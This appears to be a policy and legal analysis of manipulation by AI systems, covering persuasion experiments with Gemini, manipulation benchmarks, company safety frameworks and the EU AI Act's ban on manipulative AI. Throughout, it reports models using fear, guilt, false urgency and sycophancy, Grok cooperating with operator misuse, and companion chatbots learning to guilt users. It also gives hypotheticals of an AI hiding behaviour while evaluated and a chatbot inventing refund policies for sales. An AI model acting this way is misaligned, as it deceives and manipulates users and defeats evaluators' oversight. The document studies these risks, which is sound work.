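A second language model checked every Gemini reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation condition and 8.8% in the goal-only condition, where Gemini was not asked to use any. Yet the two conditions had almost the same effect on policy views and behaviour, with no detectable difference between them.

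Compared with giving Gemini only a goal, instructing it to manipulate significantly affected 3 of the 12 outcomes across the policy, finance and health experiments. It strengthened more views in finance, and both strengthened and flipped more views in health. Frequent manipulation therefore did not reliably predict a greater effect. However, the researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy experiments, so it is unclear whether the stronger results in health came from the tactics or from a livelier conversation.

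People were less likely to change their minds or do what Gemini was steering them toward in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their minds where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers revised these correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The correlations do not show that fear backfires, because Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting.

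The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a harder set, where human judges often disagreed too. The counts can probably show that one condition contained far more manipulation than another, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Results from one country may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, for example, they were more likely to take action but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so they don't show whether AI was more or less manipulative in India.

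The study measures efficacy better than it measures manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because an honest argument can also change someone's mind. The card condition was also one-sided, so the results show what Gemini added beyond one-sided written material, rather than beyond balanced information or no information. Moving an imaginary investment into a riskier fund is also very different from losing one's savings.

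### Benchmarks without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) don't use human participants. Some score a model's replies to fixed prompts, and others have another model play the user. These benchmarks are best at measuring propensity.

*CogManip* (2026) has 1,000 scenarios and scores models on 15 manipulative strategies. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest. Apart from GPT-5.4, the models that ranked highest for general ability also scored highest for manipulation, which suggests that manipulation may increase as models improve. GPT-5.4 ranked high for general ability but scored lower for manipulation, and its developer's training or safeguards may be why.

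A single ranking can mislead, however, because the order of the models can change with the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task, from negotiation to office-style work by AI agents. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each kind of task. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean that the order was always the same and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

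The causes of manipulation also varied. Instructions and strong incentives had the most influence when a task gave models a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while the task's difficulty mattered most when it gave them a reason to misrepresent a fact. A company that tests its model only in negotiations could therefore miss manipulation in other settings.

Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes tests from August 2025 in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always agreed to argue for controversial claims and conspiracy theories, but agreed less often when the topic was plainly harmful. In the follow-up, newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse.

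Simulated users can also distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% in the manipulation condition, and from 8.8% to 22.3% in the goal-only condition. The researchers think this probably happened because simulated users behave differently from people in conversation.

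A simulated user also has no savings to lose, no year-long relationship with an AI companion and no private messages for a system to exploit. The study of 10,101 people fills only part of this gap, because participants had only a few dollars at stake in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Companionship, romance and mental health still need testing, according to the study. Today's tests could therefore underestimate the influence of a companion that knows its user well, and overestimate what a chatbot can do when people are risking their own money and have time to ask a friend.

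### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company's critical capability levels mark the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition includes no numerical threshold, and the company describes the level as exploratory.

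The process has several steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company runs early-warning tests.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, set to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, internal and external experts assess how close it is to the critical level.
4. The company then plans its response, which usually means adding safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead.
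5. A model that does reach the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 British participants. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed people's views and behaviour more than cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often, but the two models did not differ significantly in efficacy. The company concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold, but did not give a figure for that threshold.

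That test measured opinions on a topic and people's willingness to sign a petition or donate. The study published four months later found the much larger effects on investment choices. These effects show how much the result can depend on the subject a company chooses to test. They do not show that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level, because changing an imaginary portfolio is not severe harm.

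The critical level also covers only misuse, in which someone uses a model's abilities to cause harm. An AI companion that learned to plead because training rewarded long conversations would not fit easily under misuse, and its effect on each user might be too small to count as severe.

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This objection is especially strong for manipulation because, without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell how close a model came to the threshold or whether the company has moved it.

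### OpenAI's dropped category and xAI's word game

OpenAI used to grade persuasion directly. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked it as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting autonomously. The grades were low (not yet a significant problem), medium, high and critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The company now tracks a risk under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would address the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its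 products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for this, because political persuasion usually works slowly and opponents can answer it, so it seems unlikely to cause sudden and irreversible harm. But suddenness and irreversibility are better criteria for weapons than for manipulation, which can harm a very large number of people slightly. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", the company's label for risks that need more study before it can track them. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

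OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation among its key risks. The company wrote this framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation for regulators but does not include it among the dangers it voluntarily tracks most closely.

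xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It has a section on how the company addresses each of the other three, but none on manipulation.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, relies on a single test under this heading. In the word game MakeMeSay, the model tries to get another model to say a secret word within 15 turns, without saying the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Because it did badly at such a simple test, xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

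That conclusion is hard to justify. The opponent was a small language model with no feelings or money to exploit, and Zaman and colleagues found that manipulation in one kind of task is a poor predictor of manipulation in another. xAI's report has more relevant results elsewhere. In tests of sycophancy, for example, Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers in 35% of paired conversations when the user expressed opposite beliefs. But xAI lists this result under loss of control, so it does not count it when assessing manipulation.

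The Shanghai AI Laboratory also includes persuasion and manipulation among five risks it assesses in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have no common test or score, so a finding that one company's model is below the threshold cannot be compared with another's.

### Systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models with systemic risk. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, published on 10 July 2025, is the part that deals with manipulation.

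METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for companies that follow the Code. Under this framework, a risk is systemic if a model could foreseeably cause large-scale harm, for example to people's health, their fundamental rights or public security. Harmful manipulation is one of the four main categories, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. xAI takes the term "harmful manipulation" from the Code and describes it as the risk that people will misuse highly manipulative models and cause large-scale harm.

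A signatory has to assess this risk and keep it at an acceptable level. The framework from xAI, which follows the chapter's approach, breaks the work into stages:

1. The company identifies ways in which the model could cause large-scale harm and writes scenarios for them.
2. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents, surveys and research on vulnerable groups.
3. It tests the model, for example through simulations, attempts to break its safeguards, and studies with people.
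4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it is.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

If the risk is too high, the company can train the model to refuse more requests, restrict some features to trusted customers, or give consumers a more limited version than businesses. It then assesses the risk again. xAI also commits to a full assessment at least once a year.

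The difficult stage in assessing manipulation is deciding what is acceptable. Suppose a test finds that a model flips 65% of investment choices, while a leaflet flips 35%. To estimate large-scale harm from that result, the company has to guess who would use the model, how many people they would reach, how long the effect would last and what those people would lose. Different guesses could lead two companies to opposite conclusions from the same result.

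### How the duty differs from the ban

The systemic-risk duty concerns what a model could enable on a large scale, while Article 5 concerns what someone does with an AI system and can apply to harm to a single person.

| | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Systemic-risk duty |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems, whatever model they run on | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Providers of those models |
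| Kind of harm | Significant harm to a person or group | Large-scale harm to the public or society |
| What the law requires | Not carrying out the banned practice | Assessing the risk and reducing it to an acceptable level |

A small companion app could breach Article 5 by pressuring a dependent user into spending his savings, even if its model is far too weak to raise systemic risk and the same tactics would fail on almost everyone else. But the provider of a very persuasive model has to manage the risk even if nobody has yet used the model to manipulate anyone.

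Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. Suppose a company builds a sales chatbot on a large model and secretly instructs it to frighten elderly customers into buying insurance they do not need. The company may breach Article 5 as the chatbot's provider or deployer. The model's provider has a separate duty to consider this kind of misuse if it could happen on a large scale. In tests by xAI, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32% of the time when the operator's instructions encouraged it, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. Following the Code does not exempt either company from the ban. The Commission itself supervises providers of general-purpose models.

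Article 5 sets no numerical threshold for manipulative capacity, so no benchmark score, odds ratio or percentage of manipulative replies makes a system lawful or unlawful. A single cut-off would also be hard to defend on the current evidence, since the same model had large effects on investment choices and small or negative effects on health choices.

Test results can still matter as evidence. If an insurer's own trials showed that its chatbot persuaded many confused customers to buy useless policies, the insurer could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable, even if the chatbot had scored low on a word-game test.

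## Unacceptable risk: the case for a ban and how its wording changed

For most risks, the AI Act requires companies to take precautions but lets them continue the practice. Article 5 prohibits the practice entirely, so it needs a stronger justification than a duty to manage risk does.

Before the Act existed, people already disagreed about whether the EU should ban any use of AI. In 2018 the Commission set up a group of experts to advise it on AI. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that members soon complained that industry pressure had made the group drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. But manipulation came up repeatedly in the Commission's 2020 public consultation, as *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) reports.

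The case for a ban has four steps:

1. Manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy.
2. AI makes manipulation personal, adaptive and cheap on a large scale.
3. People cannot guard against influence that they do not notice.
4. Disclosure and risk management are therefore not enough.

### An everyday wrong

Tegan Cohen argues that manipulators put their own aims in place of the target's and deny the target a chance to examine them. A government that wants people to smoke less can ban tobacco or print frightening pictures on the packets, and smokers can see its aim in either case. A tobacco company that pays influencers to slip cigarettes into posts for teenagers hides its aim. On this view, even well-meant manipulation wrongs people, and only exceptional circumstances justify it.

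However, people often manipulate each other, and the law mostly does not intervene. A father's guilt trip may be wrong without being a matter for a regulator. Tegan Cohen accepts this and calls the idea of eradicating manipulation fanciful. The wrongness of manipulation therefore cannot justify a ban by itself, and the case for one depends on AI making the problem considerably worse.

### What AI adds

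Tegan Cohen gives three reasons to think it does. First, machine learning can find one person's weaknesses and adjust to how that person responds. In a pitch to advertisers leaked in 2017, for example, Facebook's Australian branch said it could infer when young users felt stressed or insecure, although the company denied targeting them on that basis. Second, automated systems can deliver tailored messages to millions of people, out of public view. Shoppers have learned to see through prices ending in .99 because everyone sees them and journalists write about them, but an advertisement aimed at one person gets no such scrutiny. Third, machines do not get tired or discouraged.

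Critics think the danger is exaggerated. Grady (2022) calls fears of technological mind control unfounded in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation. The evidence that subliminal cues work is weak, which supports his view. The evidence on tailoring is also weaker than the argument for a ban suggests, since personalisation added very little in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

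But those experiments covered only short conversations, and a model did learn to target susceptible users in simulations by Williams and colleagues. It is therefore plausible but not well established that AI makes manipulation more personal.

The claim about cost is stronger. Suppose a scam takes ten minutes of conversation and works on one person in 1,000. A human fraudster would need about 167 hours of conversation per victim. A chatbot could hold a million of these conversations and find 1,000 victims, even if it were no more persuasive than the fraudster. The case for a ban therefore does not require AI to be better at manipulation than people.

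### Why not warnings, risk management or existing law

Tegan Cohen argues that privacy notices protect people poorly because people cannot foresee how a company will later use the data it collects. Even someone who refuses to share data is exposed, since a system can infer their weaknesses from data shared by similar people.

Warnings during the conversation are more promising, since they greatly reduced the chatbot's influence in the disclosure experiment described earlier. But those warnings depended on information that a manipulative company would be unlikely to share.

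Even people who notice an attempt to influence them are sometimes swayed by it, as the companion's plea shows. The third step of the argument is therefore too narrow, but the conclusion is stronger, because disclosure helps even less against influence that works when people can already see it.

Risk management suits a product that does something useful and sometimes goes wrong, such as software that sorts job applications. It makes less sense for a system that works by manipulating people into serious harm, because such a system has no legitimate use to preserve.

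Another objection is that other laws already deal with the problem. Google and Microsoft wanted the EU to rely largely on existing rules for AI in general, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don't comply* (2021). Grady makes the same point about manipulation and adds that a ban would hold back legitimate products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wanted stronger rules, also thought the proposed bans added little. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main consumer law in this area, already prohibited practices that materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour, even if they caused no physical or psychological harm.

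That directive, however, covers only businesses dealing with consumers, and only decisions about products. Article 5 can also cover a political campaign, and it applies as soon as someone puts a system on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that the average consumer is an awkward standard for judging a message written for one person.

The worry about legitimate products is harder to dismiss. Tegan Cohen warns that a badly drafted ban could lead firms, especially small ones, to abandon useful work that the law was not meant to stop. Cohen would restrict only influence tailored to an individual through profiling, and would exempt apps that people choose for their own goals, such as drinking less, if they expressly agree to the techniques. This would make the law clearer and protect ordinary shop displays and web design, but it would also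 allow a companion app to send the same plea to every user, which is a serious drawback.

The argument therefore justifies a ban on some manipulative systems but not on every system that steers people.

### How the wording changed

The first public version was much broader than the current law. On 14 April 2021 a draft leaked that covered AI systems manipulating "human behaviour, opinions or decisions" to a person's detriment, as the BBC's *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* reported. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021), adds that the manipulation could work through "choice architectures" (how a service arranges people's options) or other parts of a user interface. The draft also covered using information or predictions about a person or group to target their vulnerabilities, according to EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring,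 Limit 'High-Risk' Uses*.

A week later the Commission published its official proposal, which banned only subliminal techniques and exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, and required physical or psychological harm. The Council of the EU, where Member State governments meet, and the European Parliament then widened the ban again.

| Version | Techniques | Intent | Vulnerabilities covered | Harm |
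|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, April 2021 | Manipulation through choice architectures or other interface elements | Not required | Any that a system targets using information or predictions about a person or group | Detriment to the person |
| Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | Subliminal techniques | "In order to" distort behaviour | Age, physical or mental disability | Physical or psychological |
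| Council compromise, 29 November 2021 | Subliminal techniques | Objective or effect | Social or economic situation added | Physical or psychological |
| Final text, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Significant harm, including financial harm |

The Commission refused to discuss the leak. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict (2021) said that any text seen before the official date was by definition not "legitimate". The Commission's reasons for narrowing the ban therefore have to be partly inferred. One likely reason is that the leaked wording had no obvious limit. Every website arranges people's options somehow, and the policy analyst Daniel Leufer, quoted by the BBC, asked who would decide what was to somebody's detriment. But the Commission had only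 a week to react to such criticism, so it may have settled on the narrower text before the leak.

The Commission gave another reason in the proposal's explanatory memorandum. It argued that data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover other manipulative practices affecting adults, because those laws ensure that people are properly informed and free to refuse profiling. The Commission was thus relying on the kind of disclosure and consent that is inadequate according to the case for a ban.

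Its examples were as narrow as the text. In one, an AI system finds the inaudible sound that best keeps lorry drivers at the wheel longer than is safe. In the other, a talking doll encourages a child to attempt increasingly dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought these examples "border on the fantastical". When the draft leaked, Veale had told the BBC that technology firms using AI to manipulate users might have to change their practices. Three months later, he and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the official version might have little practical effect.

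### Who pressed for which change

**Techniques.** Companies and campaigners both criticised the word "subliminal". Google and Facebook said it was unclear, according to a 2022 policy paper by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The American privacy group EPIC also found it vague, but wanted the ban to cover any manipulative technique instead. Uuk agreed, and gave the example of an AI system that works out from someone's water bottle that they are thirsty and shows them an advertisement for a cold drink. The advertisement is not subliminal because the person can see it, even if they don't know why it appeared at that moment.

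Governments had similar doubts. In written comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Belgium complained that the proposal did not define subliminal techniques, harm, or the causal link between them. Parliament eventually kept "subliminal" and added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the wording quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. The change gave the campaigners most of what they wanted but did little for those who wanted clearer terms, because the Act does not define the added terms either.

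According to Uuk, BEUC wanted to delete "in order to" because the phrase would require a regulator to prove intent, and AI can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that few vendors would admit to such an intention. Sellers of software for spying on partners, for example, already market it as a way to keep track of children.

On 29 November 2021, the Council's Slovenian presidency circulated a compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), which replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". A revised recital also made clear that nobody had to intend the harm, a point on which Tegan Cohen had found the proposal ambiguous. The presidency's list of main changes did not mention the new wording on effects, although it may matter more to enforcement than any other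 amendment to these two bans. Without it, a companion app that learned through training alone to plead with users would probably have been outside the ban.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that many AI systems target groups rather than individuals. EDRi and Amnesty International also wanted a longer list of protected vulnerabilities. The Council of the EU included people's social or economic situation about 18 months before Parliament voted, though the Future of Privacy Forum credits Parliament with adding it. Parliament's amendments extended Article 5(1)(a) to the manipulation of groups, which the Future of Privacy Forum explains as a way to prevent discriminatory effects.

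The Commission's proposed ban would not have covered a chatbot that talked a pensioner out of his savings, unless the loss was likely to harm him physically or psychologically. BEUC asked for the ban to cover economic harm in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), and Italy did the same in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The presidency's compromise left economic harm out, on the grounds that consumer law already prohibited unfair commercial practices that cause it. Parliament eventually added it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

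Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council had agreed its position in December 2022, so negotiations between the institutions could begin. On 26 January 2024 the presidency asked the Member States to agree to the final compromise.

The final text is broader than the Commission's proposal in most respects, including the kinds of harm it covers, but it requires the harm to be "significant". A person who suffered minor psychological harm from a subliminal technique might have had a better case under the proposal.

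### Autonomy as the reason, harm as the trigger

When the Commission presented its proposal, it said the ban targeted systems that "manipulate human behaviour to circumvent users' free will", as Research Professional News' *Ethical studies of artificial intelligence systems that "distort" human behaviour* reported. The final recital, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, also refers to techniques that subvert or impair people's autonomy, but it limits the ban to cases where significant harm is likely, particularly to health or financial interests.

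Suppose an energy company's chatbot invents a story that a rival is about to go bankrupt, and 10,000 of the rival's customers switch. Their new tariff costs the same and the service is just as good. If manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the company has wronged 10,000 people. But it has probably not breached Article 5, because none of them has suffered significant harm. The ban does not cover process harm without serious outcome harm. Consumer law would be the better route against the company, since it lied to get customers.

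One argument for the harm condition is that it adds some legal certainty. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so a ban based on that concept alone would leave companies unsure what is prohibited. A financial loss or a diagnosed illness is easier to establish. But the harm condition also contains unclear terms. CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, complained that "likely to cause psychological harm" was among the new and undefined terms in the proposal, and including the word "significant" adds another matter of judgement.

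The harm condition also protects ordinary advertising. A sentimental commercial or a countdown timer may get someone to buy a coat they would not otherwise have bought, but few people think the EU should ban the software behind it. Such advertising has some protection even without the harm condition, because Article 5(1)(a) applies only when a person's decision-making is appreciably impaired, and the recital excludes common and legitimate commercial practices.

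Proportionality is a better defence. The leaked draft proposed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices, and the Act reserves its highest fines for them. Penalties on that scale make sense for a chatbot that drives people into debt, but not for one that sells them an unwanted coat. A regulator could impose a small fine for a small harm, but a ban also takes the product off the market, and a company might withdraw a harmless one rather than take the risk.

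Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suspected that the harm condition made the bans more useful as rhetoric than as law. They noted that harm often builds up without any single serious event, as the law on abusive relationships increasingly recognises. The Council addressed part of this objection in November 2021 by adding accumulated harm to the recital. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggested replacing harm tests with a test from Canadian privacy law, which allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. This test could cover the energy company's lie, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty that the harm condition is supposed to reduce.

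The harm condition is hardest to defend when the manipulation is political. If a campaign's chatbot manipulated 100,000 people into staying at home on election day, it might not damage anyone's health or finances. Tegan Cohen argues that it would still take away people's authorship of their own vote and weaken trust in elections. Consumer law would not cover this case, because the voters did not buy anything.

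Uuk proposed adding societal harm to Article 5, and suggested limiting it to harm to democracy, the rule of law and equality to keep it manageable. Lawmakers did not adopt this. However, the final text covers significant harm to a group of persons, and the recital's references to health and finances are not exhaustive. A regulator could therefore argue that a manipulated electorate is a harmed group. That argument would be untested, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

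The harm condition is therefore reasonable for commercial manipulation, where other laws cover much of what Article 5 leaves out. For elections, lawmakers would have done better to accept a narrow version of Uuk's proposal, because manipulation there damages people's choice itself and the institutions that depend on it.

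## Banned techniques and exploited vulnerabilities

An AI system that causes serious harm falls under Article 5 only if it also influenced people in one of two ways. Article 5(1)(a) applies when the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Article 5(1)(b) applies when it exploits a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and requires no special technique. Even an accurate advertisement for a ruinous loan could breach Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets people because they are poor and desperate.

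### Three kinds of technique

The AI Act does not define any of the three techniques, so companies and regulators rely on the European Commission's Guidelines. A system needs to use only one of the techniques to meet this condition.

A **subliminal** technique influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions and opinions. For example, an AI system might flash an image in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. EU law already prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. The Commission also considers newer devices, such as headsets that read brain activity and let players control a game. The game's AI could secretly train a player's brain to give away private information, such as bank details.

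Whether a cue is subliminal depends partly on who is watching. Tegan Cohen points out that the threshold of perception differs between people and shifts in the same person with tiredness, hunger and surroundings. A standard based on the average viewer would give less protection to people with weaker senses. It is also hard to prove that a cue was subliminal, because once someone has noticed it, the company can argue that it never was. The Commission's definition avoids some of these problems because it covers images that people see without realising how they are affected. But it also makes the category overlap with manipulative techniques, as the example of misdirection shows.

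Some researchers wanted to drop subliminal influence from Article 5 because the evidence for it is weak. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that any AI system had manipulated people subliminally. They still took the risk seriously, because AI could tailor the length and content of a cue to each person.

The Commission describes **purposefully manipulative** techniques as those that are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence, alter or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. One example is an AI system that plays background sounds, which users may be fully able to hear, to make them more anxious and so change what they do. Zhong and colleagues describe a real case that might qualify. Uber's system showed drivers a message that demand nearby was high when they tried to log off. It also lined up each new ride before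 the last one had ended, so they kept working unless they decided to stop. The ban would apply only if this seriously harmed someone, for instance if an exhausted driver crashed.

A **deceptive** technique presents false or misleading information, with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission's main example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative and defraud someone. Another is an AI system that detects when it is under evaluation, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. This system deceives its evaluators, but the people harmed may be its users. Article 5(1)(a) can accommodate this because it covers harm to "another person". The distorted decision would be the evaluators' approval of the system.

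Zhong and colleagues distinguish deception, which feeds false information into someone's judgement, from manipulation, which interferes with how the judgement works. A booking site deceives its customers if it falsely claims that only one room is left. If the claim is true but the site adds an alarm and a flashing clock so that nobody stops to compare prices, it is closer to manipulation. The two techniques also reinforce each other. A scammer who pretends to be a woman's grandson and says he needs money within ten minutes gives her a false belief and no time to check it.

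### What "purposefully" requires

The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation. That would be a problem for the ban, because a companion chatbot can learn in training to plead with users even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

According to the Commission, a system can count as using purposefully manipulative techniques even if no human intends the manipulation, since it may learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback. But the system does not count as using such techniques if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

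Several scholars read the word more strictly:

- Li and colleagues think it implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". Manipulation that emerges from training, such as sycophancy, would then very probably escape the ban.
- Zhong and colleagues, writing about Parliament's 2023 version, worried that developers could avoid the ban by claiming that they had triggered people's mental shortcuts unintentionally. They proposed banning any system that "invokes" manipulative or deceptive techniques.
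- *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the word for bringing mens rea, the criminal lawyer's term for a guilty mind, into the regulation of a statistical system. It recommends analysing the effects of a system's outputs instead.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear that "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) describes only the technique. The Commission judges a technique by what it is directed at, not by what anyone was thinking. According to the recital, the ban does not require an intention to cause harm. It does not require a purpose of distorting anyone's behaviour either, because the article covers techniques with that "objective" or that "effect".

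On this reading, the word "technique" distinguishes a pattern from an accident, much as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had proposed. Suppose users say goodbye to each of two companion chatbots 100,000 times a day, and neither company has told its chatbot to keep them from leaving. One chatbot makes users feel guilty in 20 of those conversations, with no common trigger. The other does so in 30,000, mostly with users who have given in before. The first chatbot's behaviour looks incidental, while the second's is a technique. The Commission gives no figure for when incidental behaviour becomes a technique.

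Even the first company has to take precautions. The Commission suggests being open about what the system can and cannot do, giving users suitable controls, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards. Its example is a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water. The provider wanted to make people healthier, but the ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour this harmfully and the provider did nothing suitable to prevent it.

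The exception therefore depends less on intention and more on whether the company took care. That helps regulators, who can request a company's test results but cannot establish a language model's intentions by questioning it. It also gives companies a reason to check for manipulation. If the ban applied only to deliberate manipulation, a company would be safest not checking. However, precautions alone do not satisfy the exception. A company that tested its product thoroughly but still released one that systematically manipulates people could not call the manipulation incidental. Its testing would mainly help determine whether it could have foreseen the harm.

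The Court of Justice might not accept the Commission's reading. If a pattern in the system's behaviour is enough, "purposefully" adds little to "manipulative", and courts usually assume that lawmakers chose each word for a reason. The Commission itself calls for a narrow interpretation of the bans, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. A company could quote that passage in its defence.

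The words "or the effect", however, suggest that a manipulative technique does not require a human purpose. If it always did, those words would add much less to the ban, although they would still matter for subliminal techniques and for deliberate tactics that worked better than planned. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees with the Commission that the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate. Krook is more cautious, concluding that the case of the Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot would breach the Act "on one reading".

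The Commission has the better argument, because a human purpose would be hardest to find in systems that learn to manipulate by themselves. Li and colleagues also overstate the problem. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines mention absolute proof, and Li and colleagues describe the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation, although the three techniques are alternatives. Still, their reading shows how a careful lawyer could misread the text. Replacing the word with "invokes" would have removed the doubt, but it would also have brought in every shop that uses star ratings to make people follow the crowd. The conditions on distortion and harm would then have had to exclude the harmless cases.

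### Hallucinations and unlabelled deepfakes

A chatbot hallucinates when it produces false or invented information that its developers did not intend. Li and colleagues mention a passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about special discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the money back after his flight. This false answer could easily have affected his decision to buy the ticket, but that does not make it a deceptive technique.

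The Commission accepts that, given the current limits of generative AI, incidental hallucinations may fall outside the ban. This applies in particular when three conditions hold:

1. The provider has properly informed users of the system's limitations.
2. The provider has built in suitable safeguards to keep false output to a minimum.
3. The system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas, such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely.

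The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the exception as if telling users about the possibility were enough. The difference matters because most chatbots already carry a warning. Li and colleagues think notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" serve more to limit the company's liability than to help users.

The third condition is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. People ask the same product for recipes and medicine doses, and the Commission does not explain whether that counts as use in health care. A provider that knows from its own data that millions of people ask its product for medical advice should not be able to rely on having called it a general assistant.

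A chatbot's false answers can also become part of how a company sells, rather than incidental errors. This would happen if an airline found that an invented refund policy sold more tickets and left the chatbot uncorrected for that reason. It would also happen if training rewarded the chatbot for each sale and it learned to invent refund policies, since the Commission accepts that systems can learn deception because it improves their performance.

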